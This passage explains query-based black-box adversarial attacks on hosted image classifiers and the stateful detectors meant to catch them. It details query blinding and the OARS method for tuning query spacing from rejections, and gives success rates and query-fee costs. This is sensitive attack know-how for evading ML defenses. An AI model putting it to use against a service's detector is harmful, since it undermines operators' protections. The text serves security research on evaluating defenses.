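2. The attacker also makes versions with tiny noise, up to 0.01 per value. Instead of querying them, the attacker assumes that they have the same label as the original.
3. Both groups serve as training data for a small surrogate classifier, which imitates the hosted one around this single picture.
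4. The attacker computes an adversarial example on the surrogate with a white-box method and submits it to the service.

The hybrid attack succeeded on 14% of images with 8,192 queries and 82 detections, about half the maximum possible. It worked only when the attacker would accept any wrong class, because random noise rarely produced examples of a chosen class. The experimenters also gave the attacker the best noise level, which a real attacker would not know. The plain transfer attack described earlier fooled an undefended classifier far more often and used no probing queries, but its substitute model needed the full training set. The hybrid attack is therefore mainly of interest to someone who lacks training data.

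### Blacklight and the 2023 rerun

Blacklight acts on a single match, so a blinded attack has to hide each query from every earlier one. Li and colleagues tested two kinds of disguise on CIFAR-10: Gaussian noise at six strengths, and shifts, rotations and zooms of at most about 10%. They ran each combination 20 times. The success rates below cover three of the six noise levels:

| Attack | Noise 0.0001 | Noise 0.001 | Noise 0.01 | Shift | Rotation | Zoom | All three |
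|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, soft labels | 85% | 60% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 80% | 60% |
| NES, hard labels | 25% | 15% | 0% | 100% | 45% | 70% | 20% |
| Boundary | 90% | 90% | 45% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| ECO | 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 95% | 10% | 5% | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% |

Blacklight detected every successful run. The attacks evidently continued after detection, since all of them failed in the main experiment, where the service rejected queries. These success rates therefore measure how much the disguise alone harms the search. Noise of 0.001 made most ECO and HopSkipJump runs fail, although the worked example above suggests that Blacklight still matches two copies at that noise level. At 0.05, no attack succeeded.

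Boundary's steady 90% conflicts with the 2% that Chen and colleagues measured. The two tests used different transformations, and Li and colleagues used an ℓ2 limit, which is looser than the ℓ∞ limit Chen and colleagues used. Under the looser limit, Boundary can stall earlier and still finish within the limit.

Li and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows all of Blacklight's settings except its secret values. For each query, the attacker computes the smallest pixel change that leaves at most a set number of hashes in common with any earlier query. If no hashes may match, the accumulated changes exceed the distortion limit after 23 queries. If 25 may match, just short of a collision, they exceed it after 533. Li and colleagues tested HopSkipJump and ECO, which need medians of 957 and 760 queries on CIFAR-10, so neither could usually finish within 533. An attack as short as SurFree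 might, but they did not test one.

Feng and colleagues ran six blinded attacks against the three detectors that reject queries. They rotated each image by up to 10 degrees, and shifted and zoomed it by up to 10%. Each run ended at its first collision. Apart from Square, no attack succeeded on as many as 5% of inputs against any of the detectors. Blinding often made attacks less successful. Against PIHA, it cut NES's success rate from 14% to 0% on ImageNet and from 39% to 0% on the celebrity portraits. Against IIoT-SDA, it cut SurFree's success rate from 91% to 0%.

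An attacker could try again after a collision instead of ending the run, so Feng and colleagues also tested attacks that replace each rejected query with a new random one. Against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, SurFree then succeeded on 79% of images without blinding and on 4% with it. On ImageNet the figures were 71% and 0%. Boundary did about equally well with and without blinding. The rejections therefore explain only part of blinding's poor results. Feng and colleagues inspected the failed runs and found that the disguised queries often got past the detector, but the search was left "wandering".

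### Why a good disguise spoils the answer

The damage is easiest to calculate for NES with soft labels. Suppose the attacker adds a small noise pattern σuᵢ to x and then applies a random transformation Tᵢ. The loss that comes back is roughly

L(Tᵢ(x + σuᵢ)) ≈ L(x) + σ uᵢ·∇L + ηᵢ

The middle term contains the gradient ∇L, which the attacker wants. The last term, ηᵢ, is the change in the loss caused by the transformation. A transformation strong enough to make the image look new usually changes the loss by far more than the small noise pattern does. The attacker then divides by σ, which is 0.001 by default, and this multiplies ηᵢ by a thousand along with the rest.

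Averaging over more queries reduces the error, but slowly. Suppose the attacker subtracts L(x) from every answer, and let v be the typical size of ηᵢ. The attacker then needs about 1 + (v / σ‖∇L‖)² times as many queries to estimate the gradient as accurately as without blinding. For example, if the noise pattern typically changes the loss by 0.001 and the transformation changes it by 0.05, the factor is about 2,500. Each additional query also has to get past the detector.

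Using the same transformation for every copy would avoid this error, because ηᵢ would be nearly the same each time and would cancel in the comparison. But the copies would also stay as close together as before. For example, brightening two images by the same amount does not change the pixel distance between them. The disguise has to vary between queries to fool the detector, and this variation hides the gradient.

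Some defenders use the same effect on purpose. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) proposes that the service add random noise to every query before classifying it. The noise must be small enough not to change ordinary customers' answers, yet large enough to mislead an attacker's estimates. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) explains that even slight noise works against hard-label attacks because these attacks send queries close to the decision boundary, where a tiny shift can change the label. A blinding attacker adds the same kind of noise to their own queries, and needs much more of it to disguise them.

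In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) assume that the distance between the features a detector extracts from two images is always between K_L and K_U times the distance between the images. If ordinary images lie M apart on average, a detector with false positive rate α cannot set its threshold τ above K_U·M / (1 − α). Noise larger than τ/K_L therefore always escapes detection.

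K_U is at least as large as K_L, so the guarantee covers only noise longer than the average distance between two unrelated pictures. Real detectors fail with much less noise. On ImageNet, Hooda and colleagues found that detection by both Blacklight and PIHA deteriorated when the noise exceeded about 0.01 per value.

They also measured how wider noise affects the attack, by following gradients estimated with different amounts of noise and recording how far the loss rose. Wider noise gave directions that raised the loss less. The theorem they offer to explain this is weaker evidence than the measurement. They bound the chance that the estimated gradient is too long and assume that the same bound covers the chance that it is too short, which is false when the noise is very small.

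### Where a disguise can work

Square was the exception in the 2023 rerun. With blinding, it succeeded against Blacklight on 33% of CIFAR-10 images and 25% of ImageNet images, and against PIHA on 35% and 22%. Successful runs took about two queries on average.

The reason is how Square starts. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an ℓ∞ version whose first step covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering pixel values by the full distortion limit. Convolutional networks are especially sensitive to such patterns, and the attack stops as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer, so some images need hardly any search. For those images, the disguise only has to get a query or two past the detector, and the attack hardly depends on the small differences between answers that the disguise would obscure.

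When the stripes fail, Square searches with random squares, and this search depends on accurate answers like any other. That probably explains why blinding raised Square's success rate to only about a third of images. The gain appeared mainly against Blacklight, which had stopped unmodified Square completely. Against PIHA, unmodified Square already succeeded on 29% of CIFAR-10 images, and on the celebrity portraits blinding reduced its success rate from 23% to 0%.

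A better revealing function can also help if the service returns soft labels. Chen and colleagues describe one that sends two distant points for each image. The attacker picks a random direction u of length 1 and submits x + d·u and x + (d + ε)·u, where d is large and ε small. If the answers are y₀ and y₁, the estimate for x itself is

f(x) ≈ y₀ + (d/ε) · (y₀ − y₁)

This extends the straight line through the two answers back to x. It works to the extent that the network is close to linear over that distance, and averaging over several directions improves the estimate. Chen and colleagues report that soft-label NES succeeded against their detector this way, but they give no success rate or query count.

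The extrapolation magnifies errors. If d is ten times ε, a rounding error of 0.001 in each answer can put the estimate off by 0.021. The two points also lie only ε apart, making them near-copies. OSD tolerates such pairs, but Blacklight would reject the second point unless the gap were wide enough to change most of its hashes.

Attackers can also build the randomness into the search from the start. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports a hard-label attack whose random choices vary the queries so much that Blacklight, at its ImageNet settings, detected none of the runs. In the same test, Blacklight detected 95% to 100% of competing attacks' runs. Lee and colleagues also report getting a modified Boundary attack past Blacklight. Other attackers keep the ordinary search and learn from the detector's rejections, as OARS does, or hide the similarity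 with masks and replaced borders.

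## How can an attacker learn from rejected queries?

An attacker who blinds queries has to guess how different to make them, because too small a change causes a collision and too large a change spoils the answer. If the service openly refuses colliding queries, the attacker can measure the required difference instead, since each response shows whether the query fell within the detector's similarity threshold.

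OARS (Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling), by Feng and colleagues, exploits this leak. An *oracle* here answers yes-or-no questions without showing how it works. OARS first uses the detector as an oracle to find out how far apart queries must be to avoid rejection, then uses it to filter individual queries during the attack.

### What each answer reveals

The attacker can tell from each response whether the new query is too close to one they sent earlier, even without knowing how Blacklight or PIHA measures similarity or what threshold it uses. This works because the attacker knows which images they have sent, and other customers' images are rarely close enough to affect the result.

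Chen and colleagues analysed a slower version of this leak in 2019. Their detector, OSD, closes accounts, and the service keeps its encoder secret. An attacker can still submit 51 images from a new account and see whether the service closes it, which gives at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. It is more efficient to send 50 images, then further images that each have a chance p of triggering the ban, and to note which one does. The number of bits this reveals is

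[−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] / p

Chen and colleagues calculate that p ≈ 1/18 is the best choice. The ban then comes after about 68 queries on average and reveals about 5.6 bits.

The service can reduce the leak by delaying bans. Suppose it closes an account only when the account's query count reaches a power of two, and no account makes more than 2²⁰ queries, about a million. A ban can then come at only 21 points, so it reveals at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. But accounts survive up to twice as long, so a direct attack may need only half as many accounts. The schedule with 10% gaps, described earlier, gives attackers far fewer extra queries but can reveal up to 6.7 bits. An attacker would get that much only if the schedule's roughly 104 closing points were all equally likely, which would take more than 100,000 queries per account on average.

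An attacker learns much faster from rejections than from bans, because the account survives and, against Blacklight or PIHA, the attacker does not have to send 50 images before a collision is possible. A query with an even chance of colliding reveals one bit, so 68 such queries could reveal up to 68 bits, compared with 5.6 bits for an account that ends in a ban. A service could try to hide the signal by returning random answers instead of refusals.

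OARS needs to estimate only one number, the spacing at which queries stop colliding. Ten yes-or-no answers, each halving the possible range, narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. Even at one answer per 51 queries, this would use up at most ten OSD accounts, although the attack also has to work at the spacing it finds. Chen and colleagues thought bans leaked information too slowly to be useful, but their estimate of thousands of accounts was for the much harder task of imitating the encoder, which would take tens or hundreds of thousands of examples.

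### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling is a statistical method for drawing random samples from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. Suppose you want random points spread evenly over a circle, but your random number generator only gives points spread evenly over a square. You can draw points in a square that just encloses the circle and discard those that fall outside the circle. The remaining points are spread evenly over the circle. This method only requires a test of whether a point is inside the circle, not a formula for generating points there.

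The method is efficient if most draws pass the test. The circle fills about 79% of the square, so it takes about 1.3 draws on average to get a point you keep. If the circle were only a tenth as wide as the square, fewer than 1% of draws would pass, and it would take about 127. The distribution you draw from, called the *proposal distribution*, therefore has to fit the target reasonably well.

OARS targets the queries that are as similar as possible to the current image without colliding. The attacker cannot describe this set without knowing how the detector works, but can use the detector to test whether a query collides. The attacker draws a query from the proposal distribution, submits it, and keeps the query and its answer if the service responds. If the service refuses, the attacker discards the query and draws another.

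Chen and colleagues' draw-again method is a forerunner, but it requires the attacker to guess the detector's distance measure and threshold. An attacker who learns from rejected queries can use the detector's own measure without knowing what it is.

Rejection sampling alone does little for an attack whose queries nearly all collide. For example, Blacklight would reject almost all queries made with the default NES noise. Feng and colleagues therefore fit the proposal distribution to the detector before relying on rejection sampling.

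### The two phases of OARS

In the *adapt* phase, the attacker tunes one number that controls how widely the proposal distribution spreads its queries. For NES this is σ, the standard deviation of the noise. The phase is a binary search:

1. The attacker chooses a lower and an upper limit for σ.
2. The attacker takes the midpoint, makes a batch of noisy copies of the current image with that spread, and submits them.
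3. The attacker works out what share of the batch the service refused.
4. If the share is above a tolerated collision rate, the spread is too small, and the midpoint becomes the new lower limit. Otherwise it becomes the new upper limit.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the attacker uses the upper limit as the spread.

The search looks for the smallest spread that passes because closer queries generally give a more accurate gradient.

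In the *resample* phase, the attacker runs the attack with the tuned spread and replaces each rejected query with a new random draw, up to a retry limit. If the retries run out before the attacker has all the planned answers, the attack continues with those it has, as long as there is at least one. On CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues set the retry limit for gradient queries to 5 for NES and 20 for HopSkipJump and QEBA.

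The detector stays on throughout, and the attacker does not need to know which detector it is. Feng and colleagues used the same search settings against every detector and varied them only between attacks and data sets. They based the search limits on values that usually work for the ordinary attack on an undefended classifier, so the search covers only spreads at which the attack has a reasonable chance of working.

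### A worked case: NES on CIFAR-10

For NES on CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues search for a spread between 0.05 and 0.5 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. They use 10 rounds of 20 queries and allow no collisions. Each search therefore takes 200 of the about 1,500 queries used in the average successful attack against Blacklight.

Suppose a detector stops matching noisy copies at a spread of 0.12. The search starts at 0.275, the midpoint of the range from 0.05 to 0.5. The service answers all 20 copies, so the upper limit drops to 0.275. The next midpoint, about 0.163, also passes. At 0.106, the service refuses some copies, so the lower limit rises to 0.106. The search then tries 0.134 and 0.120, and both pass. After ten rounds, the remaining interval is 0.45/2¹⁰ wide, or about 0.0004.

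Against Blacklight's default settings, the search probably gets no rejections to learn from. At a spread of 0.05, each pixel value moves by about 13 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. Roughly 29% of the values in two noisy copies then fall in different bins, so the chance that a 20-value window matches is about 0.71²⁰, or one in a thousand. For most images, every batch should pass, and the search should end at the bottom of its range. If so, NES gets past Blacklight on CIFAR-10 mainly because the range starts at 50 times the default noise. The tuning would matter more against a stricter detector.

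A batch of 20 is also a rough test. If the true collision rate at some spread is 5%, all 20 queries pass about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The tuned spread can therefore cause occasional collisions, which the resample phase has to handle.

The detector's store of past queries also grows during the attack, so a noise spread that avoids rejection during tuning may be too small later. If any two noisy copies of an image have a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching, the twentieth copy has about a 2% chance of matching an earlier one, and the thousandth has about a 63% chance. In practice the risk grows more slowly, because the attack moves to new images and its older queries become less similar to the new ones.

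The published description does not make clear how often the attacker has to tune. The pseudocode puts the tuning search inside the gradient routine, which would repeat it for every gradient. At 200 queries per search, an attack of 1,500 queries could compute at most seven gradients, so the implementation may tune less often than once per gradient.

### The assumption that collisions fall as the spread grows

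Binary search works only if the collision rate falls steadily as the spread increases, which Feng and colleagues state as an assumption. If the rate rose and fell, a single batch would not show which half of the range contained the answer.

Hooda and colleagues provide some support for it. They analyse a toy detector that rounds every pixel value to the nearest whole number of bins and matches two images only if all the rounded values agree. If an image sits at the centre of its bins and the attacker adds Gaussian noise with spread β, measured in bin widths, the chance of a match is

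(2Φ(1/(2β)) − 1)^d

where d is the number of pixel values and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. This always falls as β grows, and for images as large as CIFAR-10's it falls abruptly. With d = 3,072, the chance is 99.8% at β = 0.10, about 7% at 0.15 and practically zero at 0.20. A binary search can easily find such a sharp edge. The bound that Hooda and colleagues publish is much weaker than this formula, because it uses the chance that every value leaves its bin, although one is enough to prevent a match.

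Real detectors match queries more loosely than the toy detector does. Blacklight, for example, accepts a match on half its hashes. Hooda and colleagues therefore also tested Blacklight and PIHA on small photographs and on ImageNet, at four noise levels. At higher noise levels, both detectors produced more false positives when set to detect the same share of noisy copies. This fits the assumption, at least for Gaussian noise.

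Lee and colleagues ran OARS against Blacklight and recorded the noise spreads it settled on. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump ended with uniform noise between −8.1 and 8.1 levels, and Boundary ended with Gaussian noise. Both had a standard deviation of 4.7 levels. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 3.8 and 4.0 levels, or about 0.015 on the 0-to-1 scale. This agreement between different attacks suggests that the adapt phase measures a property of the detector. The results also support the calculation that Blacklight stops matching copies at a spread well below 0.05.

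A detector can mislead the search by adding randomness to its decisions. Lee and colleagues designed one that rounds pixel values up or down partly at random, so two similar images sometimes look different by chance. With ordinary rounding, the search set HopSkipJump's noise range on CIFAR-10 to ±14.9 levels. With random rounding, it stopped at ±13.7, which they report was less than the attack needed to get past the detector. The attacker then starts the resample phase with too narrow a noise range, which causes more collisions than the tuning suggested.

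A defender could also break the assumption by refusing images that look very noisy. The refusal rate would then be high at both ends of the range, so a refused batch could mean the spread was too small or too large.

### Changing the gradient, the step and the boundary search

Feng and colleagues tried to change the original attacks as little as possible. If an attack already drew random queries, they kept its distribution and tuned the spread. If it used a fixed size, such as a fixed step, they tuned that size and built a proposal distribution from the queries it could produce.

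**Estimating a gradient.** In the NES formula given earlier, OARS replaces the small fixed σ with the tuned spread σ*, and sums over the m copies that received answers instead of all n:

g = (1/σ*m) · Σ L(x + σ*uᵢ) · uᵢ, over the m accepted copies

The estimate is otherwise the same. The number of copies m equals n if the retries succeed and may be smaller if they fail.

**Taking a step.** Ordinary NES moves each pixel value by a fixed amount λ in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls the image back inside the distortion limit:

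x′ = Proj(x + λ · sign(g))

OARS replaces the step size λ with λ*, the smallest step size that avoids collisions. To find λ*, the attacker submits images in which each pixel value is randomly moved up or down by λ. These changes are the same size as real steps, so the attacker can test a step size before knowing any gradient. If a real step later collides, the attacker tries again along a different gradient direction, up to 20 times for NES on CIFAR-10.

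The search for λ* is also set to 10 rounds of 20 queries, which could double the number of queries used for tuning. But for CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues list 0.1 as both the lower and the upper limit, so there is nothing to search for. A step of 0.1 is also twice the distortion limit of 0.05, so it moves every pixel value to one end of its allowed range. Two successive images then differ by 0.1 wherever the estimated direction has changed sign and are identical everywhere else. Consecutive steps therefore collide only if the gradient estimate hardly changes.

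**Locating the boundary.** The last few queries of an ordinary binary search are so close together that they almost always collide. OARS stops the search when the gap between queries reaches a minimum distance r. For example, if the search starts with two images 16 units apart and r is 1, it moves 8, 4, 2 and 1 units, then stops. The attacker picks r uniformly at random between 0 and an upper limit a, and tunes a by binary search. If a query still collides, the attacker uses the previous query instead, which amounts to doubling r.

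This leaves the attacker less sure where the boundary is. HopSkipJump can tolerate this because it also uses wider noise to estimate the gradient. Its estimate is

g = (1/ζn) · Σ (φᵢ − φ̄) · uᵢ

where ζ is the radius of the noise, φᵢ is 1 if the i-th copy is adversarial and −1 if it is not, and φ̄ is the average of the φᵢ. If all the copies fall on the same side of the boundary, every φᵢ equals φ̄ and the estimate is zero. A starting point further from the boundary makes this more likely, but a larger ζ makes it less likely, because the copies reach further. The two changes partly offset each other.

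These are the changes to the other five attacks:

| Attack | Gradient estimate | Step | Boundary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Not used | Changes several random squares at once and tunes the smallest number that avoids collisions; repeats this for each smaller square size | Not used |
| HopSkipJump | Tunes the radius of the noise | Uses the smallest step that avoids collisions | Stops at a tuned distance |
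| QEBA | As HopSkipJump, with noise from its smaller family of patterns | As HopSkipJump | As HopSkipJump |
| SurFree | Not used | Tunes how far it turns towards each random direction | Stops its final search at a tuned distance |
| Boundary | Not used | Tunes the size of the random sideways move | Tunes the size of the move back towards the original |

The Square attack usually makes smaller changes as it refines a nearly successful image. Changing several small squares at once keeps the queries apart, but the attacker can no longer tell which square helped. The Boundary attack normally shrinks its moves when too few recent queries were adversarial, and OARS sets a minimum size for these moves so that the queries don't collide.

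The published settings are less complete than they appear in the table. For HopSkipJump and QEBA on the three image tasks, Feng and colleagues list up to five retries but no step-size search. They list no settings for Boundary.

The same approach can work on other kinds of input if a single number controls how different the queries are. Feng and colleagues tried a version for text classifiers, with edit distance (the number of single-character changes between two texts) as that number. The attacker tunes the edit distance until the detector stops rejecting queries, then creates queries by adding or removing spaces and words.

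### Why widely spaced queries can still give a usable gradient

Query blinding and OARS both make queries less alike, but blinding adds an unknown error to each answer, while an OARS attacker increases the noise added to each query. The OARS attacker knows each noise pattern uᵢ exactly and multiplies it by the loss it produced, so the change that gets a query past the detector is also the one whose effect the attacker wants to measure.

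A larger σ still makes the gradient less local. The effect shows up when the loss is written as a series around x:

L(x + σu) ≈ L(x) + σ u·∇L + (σ²/2) uᵀHu

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. NES multiplies each loss by its noise pattern u, divides by σ and averages. The middle term then gives the gradient ∇L. The other two terms cancel on average because they have the same value for u and −u, which are equally likely. The first error that does not cancel comes from the next term in the series. After the division by σ, it grows with σ², so doubling σ roughly quadruples it.

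For a network that is close to linear around x, this error stays small over a fairly long distance. Chen and colleagues relied on the same property for their soft-label attack with two distant points. Larger noise also helps because the L(x) term never cancels completely with a finite number of copies, and dividing by a larger σ makes the remainder smaller. The larger σ also reduces the effect of rounding errors in the returned probabilities.

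Chen and colleagues found that label-only NES can tolerate some extra spacing. The attack remained reasonably successful when they let the variants of each noisy copy differ by up to 0.064 per pixel value instead of 0.001, which raised the average distance from an image to its 50 nearest variants from 0.032 to 2.32. But in their strongest blinding tests, it remained so only when σ, the other kind of noise, was at most about 0.01, a fifth of the smallest value in Feng and colleagues' soft-label search. One likely reason is that the label-only attack starts from an image of the target class and must keep enough of its noisy copies in that class to learn anything from their labels.

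The Boundary attack was less successful. When Chen and colleagues made its steps large enough to avoid OSD, it no longer converged. Feng and colleagues got a tuned version past Blacklight, but Blacklight probably requires less spacing between queries. With the 4 levels of noise that Lee and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, two noisy copies of an image are about 1.2 apart in unscaled ℓ2 distance, whereas the pixel-distance version of OSD had a threshold of 5.07. The two thresholds are not strictly comparable, because OSD averages over 50 neighbours, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an attack can work against one detector and fail against the other.

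The distortion limit also restricts how far apart some queries can be. An attacker can send noisy copies well outside the limit as probes, but the adversarial example and the candidates that NES or Square tests along the way must lie inside it. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, two candidates can differ by at most 0.1 per pixel value, so on CIFAR-10 they are at most 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, apart. If half of their values are at opposite ends of the allowed range and the rest agree, they are 3.9 apart. A detector that refused any query within 5.07 of a stored image would therefore reject most second candidates, however well the attacker had tuned the noise. It would also reject more ordinary images than OSD does at that threshold, because OSD averages the distances to an image's 50 nearest neighbours, and the nearest one is closer than that average.

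Lee and colleagues tested OARS against their own detector, which forces queries to be spaced farther apart than Blacklight does. It uses bins 80 levels wide instead of 50, and forced Boundary to use noise of about 8 levels on CIFAR-10, twice as much as Blacklight did. Neither HopSkipJump nor Boundary found an adversarial example within 50,000 queries for any of the 20 CIFAR-10 and 20 ImageNet images. Without a detector, HopSkipJump needed 20,000 to 24,000 queries and Boundary 30,000 to 35,000. The wider spacing may explain these failures, but in the same tests both attacks also failed against Blacklight on every CIFAR-10 image, whereas Feng and colleagues beat Blacklight on most images with the same two attacks. At least some of the difference must therefore come from how the two teams set up OARS.

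## How well do rejection-guided attacks work, and what do they cost?

Feng and colleagues tested OARS on four classification tasks: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, the CelebaHQ portraits and malware for industrial devices. They defended the three image tasks with Blacklight and PIHA and the malware task with IIoT-SDA, all with default settings. They used 100 inputs for each combination of task, detector and attack, with a limit of 100,000 queries per input. They picked the target class at random for the three targeted attacks (NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA).

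The team ran each attack in five versions. Two were the baselines from the earlier sections, the unmodified attack and the blinded one, which both ended at the first collision. Two more, again with and without blinding, replaced each rejected query but did not change the spacing between queries. The last was full OARS. Comparing these versions shows how much of the gain comes from persisting after a rejection and how much from tuning.

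### Success rates

Blacklight stopped every unmodified attack on the image tasks, so the next table shows only the results for attacks that replaced rejected queries (resampling) and attacks that used full OARS. The number in brackets is the average number of queries in successful runs.

| Attack | Answers and goal | CIFAR-10, resampling only | CIFAR-10, full OARS | ImageNet, resampling only | ImageNet, full OARS |
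|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Soft labels, chosen class | 0% | 99% (1,540) | 0% | 100% (10,551) |
| Square | Soft labels, any wrong class | 0% | 93% (218) | 0% | 84% (173) |
| HopSkipJump | Hard labels, chosen class | 0% | 82% (1,615) | 0% | 50% (27,620) |
| QEBA | Hard labels, chosen class | 0% | 98% (1,294) | 0% | 50% (37,924) |
| SurFree | Hard labels, any wrong class | 79% (48) | 81% (145) | 71% (204) | 93% (1,006) |
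| Boundary | Hard labels, any wrong class | 7% (682) | 98% (3,302) | 28% (1,024) | 38% (4,262) |

On CIFAR-10, all six attacks now succeeded on at least 81% of images. On ImageNet, NES still succeeded every time, but HopSkipJump and QEBA succeeded on only half the images and Boundary on 38%. These last three attacks receive only the predicted class from the classifier.

The remaining image results for full OARS are these:

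| Attack | Blacklight, portraits | PIHA, CIFAR-10 | PIHA, ImageNet | PIHA, portraits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% (7,719) | 83% (1,646) | 92% (8,578) | 97% (7,205) |
| Square | 96% (211) | 99% (191) | 87% (203) | 100% (227) |
| HopSkipJump | 77% (31,512) | 76% (2,811) | 91% (29,998) | 90% (30,934) |
| QEBA | 93% (8,931) | 95% (1,384) | 96% (22,947) | 100% (6,984) |
| SurFree | 98% (167) | 67% (155) | 100% (1,892) | 100% (175) |
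| Boundary | 73% (1,974) | 90% (915) | 46% (1,278) | 70% (683) |

HopSkipJump and QEBA succeeded on more than 90% of ImageNet images against PIHA, so image size can't fully explain their 50% success rate against Blacklight. Boundary did poorly on ImageNet against both detectors, probably because the minimum move size that OARS sets for it leaves many runs stuck outside the distortion limit.

For every combination of task and detector, at least one attack had a success rate of 99% or more, as Feng and colleagues emphasise. But that is the best result from six attacks, and an attacker facing an unknown detector would have to guess which one to use. The choice is easy if the service returns class probabilities, because NES and Square always had success rates of at least 83% on the image tasks. If it returns only labels, Blacklight offers some protection on ImageNet against an attacker who needs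 one particular wrong class. An attacker who will accept any wrong class can use SurFree, which needs only labels and succeeded on 93% of ImageNet images.

With only 100 inputs per test, small differences in these tables mean little. If an attack's true success rate were 50%, the measured rate would fall between about 40% and 60% in 95 out of 100 repetitions. Feng and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests against Blacklight with 1,000 images, and all six success rates were within four percentage points of those in the first run. They did not repeat the ImageNet tests with more images, so the weakest results, which come from those tests, are among the least certain.

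The published figures for QEBA against Blacklight's default settings on CIFAR-10 are slightly inconsistent. The main results list a 98% success rate with 1,294 queries, but a later comparison of settings lists 86% with 1,627. The run with 1,000 images gave 97% with 1,324, which supports the higher success rate.

The larger worry is replication. HopSkipJump and Boundary failed completely in Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, which cannot be due to chance if their true success rates are 82% and 98%. OARS can clearly beat Blacklight, but its success depends on settings that another team did not reproduce.

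### What resampling achieves without tuning

Resampling alone did not help NES against Blacklight, because replacement queries with the default noise also collide. HopSkipJump and QEBA also stayed at 0% success on all three image tasks against both detectors. These three attacks estimate gradients, and they need tuning as well as resampling.

SurFree needs little beyond resampling, which alone let it succeed on 100% of both ImageNet images and portraits against PIHA, and on 71% to 93% of images against Blacklight. Because SurFree chooses directions at random, a resampled query points in a different direction and has a good chance of passing the detector.

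Tuning SurFree often added many queries for little or no gain in success rate. On CIFAR-10 against Blacklight, it raised the success rate from 79% to 81% and the average query count from 48 to 145. The tuning search uses 100 queries, in five rounds of 20, which account for nearly all of the added queries. Against PIHA on ImageNet, resampling alone succeeded every time with an average of 555 queries, and tuning raised the average to 1,892. Tuning was worthwhile only in harder cases, such as ImageNet against Blacklight, where it raised the success rate from 71% to 93%.

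Resampling alone raised the Square attack's success rate from 29% to 90% against PIHA on CIFAR-10, but left it at 0% against Blacklight. Blacklight can match two images that differ in only a few squares because most of their pixel windows are unchanged. OARS avoids this by changing more squares at once.

*The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) mentions that OARS succeeded against Blacklight and adds that defenders can reliably measure the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy only if they test against a properly adaptive attacker.

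### The price in query fees

Feng and colleagues conclude that the detectors make attacks only slightly more expensive. Their main example is NES on CIFAR-10, which needs about 900 queries against an undefended classifier and 1,540 against Blacklight. Clarifai, Google and Microsoft charged $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries at the time, so the extra 640 queries would cost less than a dollar. The largest extra cost they give is about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet.

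Prices have barely changed since then. In July 2026, AWS charged $1 per thousand images for label detection on the first million images a month (*Amazon Rekognition pricing*), the same as in 2021 (*Amazon Rekognition reduces pricing of all Image APIs by up to 38%*). Google Cloud charged $1.50 per thousand in September 2025, with the first 1,000 each month free (*Cloud Vision pricing*). Microsoft charged ¥6.36 per thousand image-tagging calls on its Chinese cloud in August 2026 (*Azure AI Services*).

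At the AWS and Google prices, an average successful NES run costs $1.54 to $2.31 on CIFAR-10 (1,540 queries) and $10.55 to $15.83 on ImageNet (10,551 queries). An average Square run takes about 200 queries, which is within Google's free monthly allowance. New AWS customers can receive up to $200 in credits, enough for 200,000 images at the listed price.

The detector does not raise the cost of every attack by the same proportion. Feng and colleagues give an undefended query count only for NES, but their tests against OSD, which leaves the classifier's answers unchanged until a ban, show roughly what the other attacks need. Taking away the 50 or so queries for the store test gives these estimates for CIFAR-10:

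| Attack | Unmodified attack, estimated queries | OARS against Blacklight | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEBA | 900 | 1,294 | 1.4 times |
| SurFree | 100 | 145 | 1.5 times |
| HopSkipJump | 1,010 | 1,615 | 1.6 times |
| NES | 810 | 1,540 | 1.9 times |
| Boundary | 630 | 3,302 | 5 times |
| Square | 20 | 218 | over 10 times |

Of the six attacks, Square has the largest relative increase but still costs almost nothing. Boundary is the only one for which Blacklight adds more than a thousand queries, so the detector adds at most about a dollar per image to the cost of the other five on CIFAR-10.

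The $18 for HopSkipJump on ImageNet covers only the extra queries, 12,000 at $1.50 per thousand. The average successful run against Blacklight takes 27,620 queries in total, which cost $28 to $41 at $1 to $1.50 per thousand. A successful QEBA run takes 37,924 queries and costs $38 to $57.

These averages also leave out every failed run, and the attacker has to pay for those too. If an attack succeeds on a share s of images after q queries on average, and a failed run uses the full limit of B queries, the expected number of queries per success is

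q + B · (1 − s) / s

The fraction (1 − s)/s is the number of failures for each success. For NES on CIFAR-10, the formula gives about 2,550 queries, which cost at most $4. HopSkipJump on ImageNet against Blacklight fails once for each success, which raises the total from 27,620 queries to 127,620, at a cost of $128 to $191. For Boundary, the total is about 167,000 queries, which cost up to $251. These are upper limits, because some failed runs may have ended early and an attacker could give up long before 100,000 queries. But they are several times the costs that Feng and colleagues quote, and an attacker who needs one specific image to work can't make up for failing on it by succeeding on another.

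Averaging over successes can also make a weaker attack look more efficient, because the average falls if the difficult images drop out. Against PIHA on the portraits, Boundary averaged 683 queries and QEBA 6,984, but Boundary failed on 30% of the images and QEBA on none.

Feng and colleagues overstate the defender's case in one comparison. They say that unmodified attacks would cost over $100 against these detectors and usually fail, but they calculate that cost as if each attack used its full 100,000 queries. In their own baseline tests, a run ended at its first collision, which often came within a few queries.

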